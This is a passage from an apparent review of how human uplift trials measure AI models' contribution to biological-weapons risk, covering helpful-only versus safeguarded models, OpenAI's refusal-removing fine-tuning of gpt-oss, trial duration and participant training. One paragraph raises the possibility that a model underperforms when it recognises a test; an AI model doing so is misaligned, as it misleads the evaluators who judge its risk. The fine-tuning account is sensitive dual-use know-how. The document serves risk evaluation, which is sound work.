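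### What has replaced the 2024 trials

Neither result is a guide to current models. RAND itself published a very different assessment the following year, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Because it is an expert analysis rather than a repeat of the trial, it can't show that the same teams would have written better plans with newer models. But the later trials described above, which used larger laboratory samples or much stronger models, have largely replaced the 2024 trials as evidence about uplift.

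Developers also have a more settled approach to the model version. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a helpful-only model in its uplift trials and expert red-teaming. In its automated tests, it ran several versions, with and without safeguards, and reported the highest score. Anthropic evaluates the safeguards separately, partly by paying people to find weaknesses in them.

It is sensible for a developer to test a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. The helpful-only trial shows how strong the safeguards need to be, and other tests show how strong they are. But this approach doesn't measure how much the finished product helps ordinary people who run into refusals and carry on. Experiments with public models can measure this. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty despite the safeguards, so the safeguards may turn out to make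 little difference.

Independent researchers often have to test public models because developers tightly restrict access to their helpful-only versions. A developer could run the helpful-only arms of a study itself, or let outside researchers use the model at a secure site.

Whoever runs the test should report which version of the model they used. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to specify the exact version, whether it is identical to the one they released, and which safeguards were active. If refusals affected the results, the report should include how often they occurred. Ideally, developers would test the model both with and without safeguards. Publishing only the result with safeguards could make a model look much less dangerous than it would be if the safeguards failed.

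### Whether a helpful-only model shows the worst case

A model without safeguards may perform worse than the same model with them, because developers usually make a helpful-only model through training, which can change more than refusals. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two chemical and biological evaluations of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. They suggest that helpful-only training may have made the model slightly less capable.

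OpenAI noticed that its research-only GPT-4 also wrote longer lists than the standard version (18 items against 10 in one case), gave more statistics, and cited sources more readily, some of which didn't exist. Longer answers could raise a participant's completeness score even if refusals had no effect. Comparing the two versions therefore measures the effect of everything the training changed, although refusals probably account for the largest part of that effect on dangerous tasks.

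Removing a model's refusals does not remove every safeguard. The developer may also have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, or tried to remove that knowledge from the model after training. A helpful-only version may therefore lack the knowledge to answer a question even though it does not refuse. Someone with the weights might be able to restore that knowledge, in which case the helpful-only result would underestimate the worst case.

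The version in the trial may also be older than the one the company releases. Human trials take time, so Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview (a copy saved partway through training). It found that the snapshot did about as well as the released model on automated tests. Reflection AI also used a pre-launch version of Beam in a trial with 20 people. Similar benchmark scores are reasonable evidence that two versions are equally capable, but people may still get better help from one than from the other.

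A model might also perform worse when its answers show signs that it has identified the situation as a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this as a possible reason why people seemed to do worse with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. The shorter deadline and small groups in those trials are simpler explanations, and there is no direct evidence that Opus 4.6 underperformed for this reason. If the problem does occur, removing a model's refusals wouldn't necessarily fix it.

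Taking the highest score from several model versions, as Anthropic does in its automated tests, helps avoid underestimating capability when the helpful-only version is weaker. It also tends to overstate capability, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If five equally capable versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points too high on average. This error is tolerable in a safety test because it makes the developer more cautious.

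Developers can't easily test every version with people, because each extra version needs another treatment group. A practical compromise is to run the automated tests on all the versions and give participants the strongest one. This gives a good estimate of what those participants can do without safeguards, but people with more practice, better tools or a specially trained model could do better.

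### Worst-case testing of open models

Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous a specially trained version could be. They objected to the common practice of estimating an open model's risk from how often it refuses harmful requests, because this tests the model as released, while a determined attacker would modify it first.

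OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate what such an attacker might do, they trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and trained others further to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They didn't release the modified models.

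After training against refusals, gpt-oss refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. In one test of written answers about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused, while the biology-trained version scored above human experts. The released version's score therefore did not show what the model could do.

In other tests, the modified gpt-oss still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that. It also did worse than a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's internal biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold.

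Data filtering seemed to make little difference. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. The comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't show that filtering never works.

The more important comparison for marginal risk was with open models that people could already download. The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but often only by a small margin. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's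 decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison was unequal because Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained the other open models. They acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst-case abilities. If similar training raised DeepSeek R1's score by 3 to 5 points, gpt-oss's lead would disappear. The unequal treatment therefore probably made the release look more dangerous than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

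A bigger limitation is that the tests didn't include people using the modified model. All the results are benchmark scores, which can be a poor guide to what a person achieves with a model's help, as the earlier comparisons between models and people show. The tests support a narrower claim, that a well-funded attacker in 2025 couldn't easily have turned gpt-oss into a biology model much stronger than those already available. Attackers with better methods might later get more out of the same weights.

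A human uplift trial with a worst-case model would be more informative than benchmarks but harder to justify, because researchers would have to build the model they are worried about and let dozens of people practise with it. They can avoid some of that risk by starting with benchmarks and moving to human trials only if the scores are high enough to cause concern.

### Models that change during a study

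The chosen model version may change before the study ends. Paskov and colleagues report that updates to its safety filters, hidden instructions or tools can also affect the results, and that these updates are often unannounced. The researchers they interviewed commonly found it hard to tell which version they were using.

Suppose participants in the example take part in two equal waves. The first wave succeeds 30% of the time with the model. The company then updates the model to refuse more often, without announcing it, and the second wave succeeds 15% of the time. If the control group's success rate stays at 10%, the study's overall uplift is 12.5 points, which matches neither the 20-point uplift before the update nor the 5-point uplift after it.

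If a model update reaches everyone in the treatment group at the same time, the comparison with the control group may still be sound, because random assignment ensures that the groups were alike at the start. As Paskov and colleagues explain, the study then estimates the effect of access to a changing product over a certain period. The problem is worse if some participants have the new version while others still have the old one, because participants are then no longer all receiving the same treatment.

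New releases have a similar effect when participants can use any model a company offers. In the Active Site trial, a participant who succeeded after GPT-5 was released might have done so because of that model, an older one, or weeks of practice in the laboratory.

The usual remedy is to fix the model version in advance. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want companies to guarantee that a snapshot will stay available for the whole study, with a label that identifies both the model and its settings. Researchers can then say which model produced a result, and others have a chance of repeating it. The company has to cooperate by freezing the filters and tools as well as the model.

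Fixing the model version makes a study less realistic. People outside the study switch to better models as soon as they can, so a year-long trial of one snapshot may measure a model that hardly anyone still uses. Researchers should fix the version if they want to learn what a particular model can do. To learn what people can do with the AI on the market, they can allow updates, as long as they describe the treatment that way and record when each model became available.

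Researchers who can't get a fixed version can ask the model the same harmless test questions every day and note when its answers or refusals change. They can then compare participants before and after the change, although each part of the study will have fewer participants and less precise results. The model is unlikely to be updated during an experiment that takes one afternoon, but it will probably be updated at least once during one that lasts several months.

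## Setting how long participants work

The longer a trial lasts, the more likely the model is to change partway through. But a short trial can miss most of what AI adds, or exaggerate it. "How long" can mean the length of one sitting, the total working hours, or the number of calendar days over which participants spread those hours.

OpenAI gave participants one session of up to five hours in its GPT-4 trial. RAND allowed each team member up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The Active Site trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

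Long sittings tire people, and total hours limit how much they can read and try. More calendar days give them time to rest and rethink and, in a laboratory, more chances to learn from failed attempts. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues had participants' samples sequenced and returned the results within 24 hours. Someone who worked for a single eight-hour day could not have acted on those results, but someone who spread the same hours over two weeks could have done so several times.

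Participants may also finish before the time limit. Most people in OpenAI's trial finished in about three hours, so a longer limit would probably have changed little for them. One experimenter told Paskov and colleagues that model cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

### How the stopping time changes uplift

Suppose that control participants succeed at a constant rate of 2% an hour and people with AI at 4% an hour. The rate applies to whoever hasn't succeeded yet, so:

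**Share who have succeeded by hour t = 1 − exp(−rate × t)**

The last column uses the same sample-size formula as before, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Working time | Control | With AI | Gap, in points | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 9.5% | 18.1% | 9 | 1.9 | about 250 |
| 35 hours | 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 | about 55 |
| 150 hours | 95% | 99.8% | 5 | 1.05 | about 175 |

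People with AI work twice as fast throughout, but the risk ratio falls from 2 almost to 1 as the control group catches up. In this example, it equals 1 + exp(−0.02t) after t hours. The gap between the groups grows at first and then shrinks. For constant rates r₀ and r₁, it is widest after ln(r₁/r₀)/(r₁ − r₀) hours, or about 35 hours here.

A critic of the model could therefore correctly report that it nearly doubles success, while its developer, using a different time limit, could correctly report that it raises success by only 5%. Designers should choose the limit to suit the threat and register it before they see any results.

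The speed-up is a steadier measure in this example. Half of the AI group has succeeded after 17 hours and half of the control group after 35, and the difference is also twofold at every other success rate. METR's comparison of two Claude models used this kind of measure. The speed-up is the same at every success rate only if AI speeds up every part of the work equally.

### When nobody can succeed early

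A constant success rate implies that some people succeed in the first hour, which is unrealistic for a task that requires a lot of learning first. Suppose nobody can succeed until they have learned the basics, which takes 40 hours with the internet alone and 20 hours with AI. After that, each person has a 2% chance of succeeding each hour, with or without AI.

| Working time | Control | With AI | Gap, in points |
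|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 35 hours | 0% | 26% | 26 |
| 150 hours | 89% | 93% | 4 |

A five-hour trial would show no uplift here, even with thousands of participants. After 35 hours, all of the AI group's successes are due to AI. After 150 hours, the 20-hour head start adds only 4 points.

A short trial can also overstate uplift if AI gives people a fast start and then leads them into a mistake that sets them back days. We can't tell from a five-hour result alone whether uplift would grow or shrink with more time.

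*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that allowed participants a second attempt at a common procedure with bacteria, which took about three days. The participants were ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the procedure.

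After a second attempt, four people in total had succeeded with ChatGPT. The paper gives the control group's final total as three, but it reports only one additional success, which would make two. The gap either halved, from 40 percentage points to 20, or stayed the same. Even if it halved, ten people are too few to show that uplift shrinks with time. Before the second attempt, experts also gave brief guidance to people who were stuck, so the later successes may have resulted more from that guidance than from the extra days.

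### Floors and ceilings

A task can hide a real difference between groups if nearly everyone fails it (a floor effect) or nearly everyone passes it (a ceiling effect). In the Active Site trial, 78% of the control group passed the micropipetting task, so AI could have raised the pass rate by at most 22 percentage points.

The time limit helps determine whether a task has either problem. The Active Site participants could not start RNA quantification until the 23rd session, which left 17 sessions (68 hours) for it and their other tasks. The short time may partly explain the low success rates on RNA quantification (7% and 10%).

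Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilots or longer working periods so that more people finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues, by contrast, think very few or no control participants should be able to complete the task. They found their own procedure too easy, and one remedy they suggest is limiting participants' time.

A tight limit works well for testing whether a model helps at all, but poorly for estimating how much it helps someone without a deadline. In the constant-rate example, cutting the limit from 150 hours to 35 increases the gap from 5 points to 25 with the same model. If the limit is so tight that the AI group also fails, the trial shows very little.

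In the study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups scored zero on one coding task, the "Evasion" task of the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), within a five-hour limit. The models may have been useless for this task, or they may have helped people make progress but not enough to score within five hours.

### Recording when people succeed and how far they get

Researchers lose less information if they record when each person succeeds. After 150 hours in the constant-rate example, the success rates differ by only 5 percentage points, but people with AI succeed about 23 hours sooner on average. This average counts anyone who doesn't succeed as taking the full 150 hours. In the Active Site trial, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on a measure of this kind.

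Averaging only successful participants' times can understate AI's effect. In the example, AI doubles people's speed, but after 35 hours, successful control participants have taken 15.5 hours on average and successful AI users 13.5. The difference is small because the slowest half of the control group hasn't finished and is missing from the average. A curve showing the share of each whole group that has succeeded by each hour avoids this problem.

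Unfinished attempts also affect the results of tests in which models work alone. Reflection AI gave its Beam model up to 2.5 hours for each attempt at ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task. Two of the 30 attempts ran out of time, and the company excluded them, which gave a success rate of 82% (23 of 28). Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 77%.

When few people finish, results from intermediate steps show where the others got stuck. In participants' first attempts at Los Alamos, most failures came on the second day. Four of five control participants and all five people with ChatGPT passed the first day, but three of the four remaining control participants and two of the five people with ChatGPT failed the second. Everyone who reached the third day passed it.

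Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Researchers then get data on every stage from every participant. But participants don't carry their mistakes from one segment into the next, so the results don't show how many people could complete the whole project.

Faster progress also doesn't always mean better work. In the Active Site trial, participants with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group did, but they were about equally likely to request the right ones. Recording only the time of the first request would have shown an advantage from AI that didn't extend to the quality of the work.

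### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The study by Zhang and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of how novices' answers change with time. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio ran it with researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. They used eight sets of problems, all on a computer:

| Task set | Number of tasks | Participants per task | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
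| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 15 | 13 hours |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 2 | 90 minutes |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 90 minutes |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 90 minutes |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 2 | 90 minutes |

Four fifths of the study's tasks had a 90-minute limit, and only one had the 13-hour limit the study is known for. People could pause the timer for breaks, so the researchers limited working hours but not calendar time.

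The study had two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, worked on the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and Python programming experience, worked on Long-Form Virology and ABC-Bench. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a task and a condition, and most did only one task.

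With models, participants could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes up what it finds. Without models, they used the ordinary internet, with a version of Google search that leaves out AI summaries.

#### What AI added

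The study's main result, the odds ratio of 4.16 discussed earlier, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The largest gap was on ABC-Bench's Fragment task, where people with models averaged 0.778 and the control group averaged 0.167.

Scores on the multiple-choice tests were low partly because people got no credit unless they selected every correct statement and no wrong ones. To reduce this floor effect, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. People with models were closer to the right answer on this measure too, at every time point, so the uplift doesn't depend on the strict marking.

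Long-Form Virology was the exception. The control group scored 0.582 and people with models scored 0.534, which isn't a significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this removed the need for a literature search, which AI would have helped with.

#### Comparison with experts and with models alone

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. For example, novices scored 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.222 for experts, and 0.413 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 0.310 for experts. Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 0.325 compared with 0.253 for novices.

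The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had 90. More time doesn't seem to help novices much without AI, but it could help experts more, because they know where to look. The result therefore shows that novices with AI and 90 minutes can match experts with no AI and at most 30 minutes, but not whether they would match them if both had the same amount of time.

The biologists who set the human baseline in *ABC-Bench* (2026) had up to five hours per task, the same limit as the novices. The two groups may still have worked for different lengths of time, because the biologists received $200 per completed task, which rewards speed, while the novices on coding tasks earned $50 an hour.

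The best model alone often beat novices who had access to models. On LAB-Bench, for example, it scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422. Participants didn't know in advance which model would be best, and about half were unsure which answer to trust when they compared models. The novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, but only by about one correct answer on 18 questions, which is weak evidence that people add something.

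#### What the 89.6% figure means

The finding mentioned earlier, that few participants had trouble with safeguards, comes from an AI system that searched participants' notes for complaints about safeguards. It found none in 89.6% of cases. The researchers asked participants to describe unhelpful or frustrating answers but didn't ask specifically about refusals, so some participants may have encountered refusals without mentioning them.

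There is also reason to doubt the AI's labelling, because it applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of control participants, who had no LLM, and to 25% of those who had one. The label may have covered more than a model refusing to answer, or the AI may have made many mistakes.

The choice of questions also affects how often models refuse. As Reflection AI notes, the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so models had less to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues gave Long-Form Virology to four models directly, two refused most or all of the prompts. The 89.6% figure is good evidence that safeguards rarely interfered with these tasks, but weak evidence that they would rarely interfere with an actual attempt to build a weapon.

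#### Other limitations

The results for six of the eight task sets come from the same ten people. Hundreds of answers show fairly precisely how those ten performed, but less precisely how novices in general would perform. Some participants had evaluated language models or practised writing prompts before, so they may have been better than a typical novice at using AI.

Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The platform logged people's use of its own models but couldn't detect a control participant using a chatbot elsewhere. The instructions for the last part of Long-Form Virology left out a requirement that 3 of the 10 marking criteria covered. The researchers marked participants on the other seven, which kept the comparison between groups fair but not the comparison with models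 alone.

### When AI help stops adding

Every 30 minutes, participants had to submit their best answer so far and rate their confidence in it. This was partly to find out when AI help "saturates", meaning that more time with it no longer improves people's answers.

On most task sets, people with models kept improving, while the control group's scores hardly changed. Scale Labs likewise says in its summary of the study that the advantage generally lasted and often grew with more time on a task. Stopping everyone after half an hour would therefore have made uplift look smaller. Zhang and colleagues don't identify a point at which AI help generally stopped adding anything.

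The exception was again Long-Form Virology, where the AI group's scores declined slightly over time. It was the longest task and showed no uplift, while some 90-minute questions showed a fourfold increase in accuracy. Longer tasks therefore don't necessarily show more uplift. Researchers need to track participants over time within one task to learn the effect of time, because tasks differ in much more than length.

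The half-hourly answers also can't locate a plateau precisely, because a 90-minute question allows only three of them, and they don't show what would happen after a week. People could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, which can distort an average over time.

Suppose half the participants find a question easy and leave after an hour, with 60% of them answering correctly. The other half keep working, but only 20% of them have the right answer. Accuracy among people still working drops from 40% to 20% when the first group leaves, although nobody has changed their answer. Researchers can avoid this by counting each person's final answer at every checkpoint after they leave.

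The control group's flat scores over a few hours are weak evidence about what a determined person could learn from the internet in a month. The scores may have stayed flat because the internet had no more useful information, or because participants, who earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, had little motive to keep reading. Someone with a stronger motive might have continued until they understood the subject.

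### Which duration fits which threat

Short sessions suit threats from people who would lose interest quickly, and tasks that someone could realistically finish in a day, such as answering a technical question or drafting an outline. They also let a developer test a new model before release. Reflection AI's planning trial with novices took five hours, and several of Anthropic's trials allowed 16 hours.

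A determined attacker may have months to work. The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, which is much closer to this, but a real attacker could keep working after that.

It might seem that uplift must disappear if people have unlimited time, because everyone in the constant-rate example eventually succeeds. But real people give up, run out of money or get caught. If they succeed at a rate r and stop for one of these reasons at a constant rate g, then:

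**Share who eventually succeed = r / (r + g)**

Suppose participants give up at a rate of 2% an hour, and 50% of the control group and 67% of the AI group eventually succeed. AI then adds 17 percentage points even without a deadline. If participants gave up at a tenth of that rate, 91% and 95% would succeed, and AI would add only 4 points.

On this model, AI matters most for people who could succeed without it but probably wouldn't persist long enough. It matters less for very persistent people, unless they face an obstacle they couldn't overcome with the internet alone, however long they worked. The result of a long trial therefore depends on how persistent its participants are, and paid students may be more or less persistent than an attacker.

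### What long trials cost

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described the main trade-off. Short, tightly controlled trials make it easier to attribute a difference to AI but may not reflect how people use AI in practice. Longer trials are more realistic, but they give participants more time to share advice or break the rules, and they give developers more time to change the model.

Long trials also lose participants. In eight weeks, 25 of Active Site's 153 participants left or missed too many sessions. At that rate, a six-month trial would lose about 44%. Suppose those who left would have done as well as everyone else, but the researchers counted them all as failures. A true gap of 25 percentage points would then shrink to 14.

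A trial's results may be out of date by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues published the results of the Active Site trial six months after it ended, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Results from a year-long trial would be even more out of date. They would still show what people could do with the older models and provide a reference point for later trials, but a developer couldn't wait for them before deciding whether to release a new model.

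Developers could use short trials for individual models and occasionally run a long trial to see whether the short ones predict its results. A long trial with regular checkpoints also provides some evidence about shorter periods, but its first day isn't equivalent to a one-day trial. People who know they have eight weeks may spend the first day reading, while people with one day will rush to produce something.

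To measure the effect of time directly, researchers could randomly assign people to a short or a long deadline as well as to AI or no AI, which makes four groups. This would show whether uplift grows or shrinks when people have longer to work, but it would be expensive, because detecting a change in uplift takes about four times as many people as detecting an uplift of the same size in a simple two-group trial.

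## Deciding how much AI training participants get

A longer trial also gives participants more time to learn how to use the AI. In his post for METR, Righetti says that trials like Active Site's measure both a model's best capability and participants' ability to use it at once. He thinks many participants may be slow to learn. He cites the 40% who never uploaded an image, though he adds that more data is needed to know whether images would have helped.

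A model can perform much better alone than people do when using it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases and randomly assigned some of the doctors to use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test these explanations. A short lesson could improve someone's prompts, but learning when to trust a model over one's own judgement probably takes longer.

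These skills change after a model comes out. People learn what it does well and copy each other's methods, and other companies build tools on it. Righetti says this could take months. The same model may therefore give people more uplift a year after its release than in the first week.

### Present skill and future skill

One experimenter told Paskov and colleagues that most studies measure how well people use AI for a task now. But a developer deciding whether to release a model often wants to know how well people would do after a few more years of improving at using AI. The experimenter said that people often confuse these two questions, and wished that studies would separate them and say clearly how to interpret their results.

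A trial can measure uplift at people's present skill with AI if its participants have about as much AI experience as the people of concern. It can't directly measure uplift at their future skill, because the developer would have to wait years for the result. The best available substitute is a trial with well-trained or very experienced users, which gives a forecast. That forecast may be too low, because an afternoon's course teaches less than years of practice, or too high, because many would-be attackers will never have a good teacher or a quiet place to learn.

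Future skill matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't tighten the safeguards on those copies later if users improve.

### Separating the effect of AI from the effect of training

Suppose 10% of untrained people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 15% succeed with AI. After a course on using AI, the rates are 12% and 25%. The course helps the control group slightly because it also teaches general habits, such as breaking a problem into steps and checking claims.

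| | Control | With AI | Uplift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Trained | 12% | 25% | 13 |
| Gain from training, in points | 2 | 10 | 8 |

If researchers train only the AI group, they compare 25% with 10% and find a difference of 15 points. The training would have produced two of those points without any AI, so attributing all 15 to AI overstates the uplift.

To fill in the whole table, researchers can use a two-by-two design, in which they randomly assign people to training or no training, and also to AI or no AI. The 15 points then split into 5 from AI alone, 2 from training alone, and 8 that appear only when people have both. Statisticians call the 8 points an interaction:

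**Interaction = (25 − 12) − (15 − 10) = 8 points**

The drawback is the number of participants. These figures again give an 80% chance of detecting each difference:

| Comparison | Difference, in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI against no AI, everyone untrained | 5 | about 680 |
| AI against no AI, everyone trained | 13 | about 140 |
| AI and training against neither | 15 | about 100 |
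| Interaction, using all four groups | 8 | about 630 |

Measuring the interaction would take about 2,500 people in total, while comparing two groups of trained people would take about 280. Most designers will have to choose one row of the first table and report their choice.

A designer who runs all four groups should report the uplifts for trained and untrained participants separately. Averaging them gives 9 points, which is not the uplift for either.

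With the same numbers, uplift can change while the model stays the same. If a fifth of the population uses AI as well as the trained group does, average uplift is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 13 = 6.6 points. Once half the population does, it rises to 9 points.

### Comparing the options

Giving no training saves money and suits studies of how much AI helps people at their current level of skill in using it, but the result depends heavily on who signs up. Computer science students and retired teachers could both count as novices in biology and still get very different help from the same model. Researchers who give no training should therefore report how much participants had used AI before. In a long trial, participants are untrained only at the start, because they practise as they go.

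Recruiting experienced users is an easy way to get people with months of practice. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of uplift for people like them. But comparing their uplift with inexperienced people's doesn't isolate the effect of AI skill, because heavy AI users may also be younger, more technical or more persistent. They may also be the least willing to join a control group, as METR found with software developers.

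Some experimenters interviewed by Paskov and colleagues measure AI skill during recruitment and accept only people at the level they want. Others accept a range, then sort people by experience before random assignment so that both groups get a similar mix. Experimenters can also adjust for skill in the analysis. This works best when skill is measured before the trial, because how much someone uses the AI during the trial depends partly on how well the task is going.

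Training everyone before assignment, as Hong and colleagues did with their four-hour course, gives the 13-point uplift. But the course teaches the control group to use a tool they are supposed to avoid. If a tenth of trained controls used AI secretly and got its full benefit, the control group's success rate would rise from 12% to 13.3%, and measured uplift would fall to 11.7 points. The practice exercises should come from an unrelated subject, so that the course doesn't partly coach participants for the test.

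Training only the AI group is reasonable if the aim is to measure the combined effect of AI and instruction. Some researchers try to make the comparison fairer by giving the control group a different lesson. *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* gave the AI group five minutes of training on ChatGPT and the control group five minutes on searching the medical literature. This gives the groups equal training time and attention, but the result still combines the effects of the AI and the lesson.

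The effect of AI training is harder to isolate without a control group. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, doctors scored higher on clinical decisions when they used AI after a course on it. The improvement could have come from the AI, the course or having already taken a similar test.

Researchers can also have an expert help participants with their prompts. Anthropic did something similar in its plant biology exercise, pairing each biologist with an LLM expert. Expert help probably comes closest to skilled future use, and it suits a threat from a group that includes one good AI user. However, it is difficult to keep the expert from contributing ideas about the task itself. The control group would also need comparable help, perhaps from a librarian who is good at searching.

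### Experiments that assigned training at random

A short lesson can matter mainly by persuading people to use the AI at all. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students taking an exam to no AI, optional access to an LLM, or optional access after about ten minutes of training. Of the students with access, 26% of the untrained and 41% of the trained used the LLM. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than untrained students with access (P = 0.027). Access without training didn't improve grades.

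Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training worked mostly by getting more people to use the LLM, though their confidence intervals are wide. Greater use is unlikely to explain the whole gain of 0.27 grade points, because each of the extra 15% of students who used the LLM would then have gained about 1.8 points, or nearly two letter grades. Either luck inflated the estimated gain, or the training also helped in other ways. A group with training but no LLM would have shown whether the training alone improved exam performance.

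The result suggests a risk in making AI use optional in an uplift trial. If three quarters of the treatment group ignore the AI, a small measured effect may reflect their reluctance to use it more than the model's capabilities.

Learning where AI is useful may matter as much as learning how to write a prompt. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to the Harvard research institute D^3, every firm got access to advanced models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly selected group also got case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The paper reports that those firms found 44% more uses for AI. Similarly, a laboratory novice may never think of showing the model a photograph, and a lesson on wording prompts wouldn't solve that problem.

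Evidence from education is mixed and harder to apply. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial by Franco and colleagues in which 572 students studied Esperanto with web browsing, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief written guidance on using it to learn. On a later exam without AI, neither ChatGPT group did detectably better than the browsing group. In another trial the paper covers, guided use of AI raised test scores by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use had almost no effect.

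Both of these trials tested what people could do after the AI was taken away, but people in an uplift experiment keep it. Results with and without the AI can be very different. In a trial of 69 young novice programmers described in the same paper, those with an AI coding tool did 1.67 standard deviations better during training but no better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. Guidance that fails to improve learning could therefore still help people complete a task with AI, and the reverse is also possible.

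Researchers also need to check whether their course changed what participants do. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) randomly assigned programming students to four kinds of brief instruction, from a simple reminder to an exercise in which they wrote prompts and got automated feedback. It tested them immediately and again about six weeks later. A delayed test would be useful in an eight-week uplift trial, because the effect of a course may wear off before people reach the hardest task. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop could change how middle-school students used an LLM, at least in the short term. It recommends measuring students' behaviour as well as asking them about it, which is sensible because people may remember a lesson without applying it.

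None of these experiments tested biological misuse, and most lasted minutes or hours. They support including some training, but they don't show how much a novice would gain from four hours of training, let alone six months of practice.

### What the Active Site transcripts revealed

When participants with AI access fail, it is hard to tell from the success rate whether the model gave bad advice, or the participant asked poor questions or couldn't carry out good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tried to find out by reviewing the Active Site participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks.

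Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at a step in the molecular cloning task that involves no hands-on work. Participants had to choose DNA fragments from a set and pick a suitable method for joining them. The team expected LLMs to be good at this if people gave them enough context.

Of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials, the trial's original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) produced the correct result, so a lack of laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many people had requested other fragments along with the right ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked which fragments each person had used in their last attempt.

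| Stage | People in the LLM group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice the rate based on the original count. They caution that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

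If all 60 people had made workable choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, roughly 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole LLM group. The actual rates were 16% in the LLM group and 18% in the control group. The 32% is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, better advice on one piece of desk work might have produced a sizeable uplift in a trial that showed no sign of any.

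Model errors may not have caused every wrong choice, since a participant could have left out essential information or ignored a correct answer. Rodriguez and colleagues claim only that model mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. The evidence also covers only one step of one task. Hands-on skill clearly remained a problem, because 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed.

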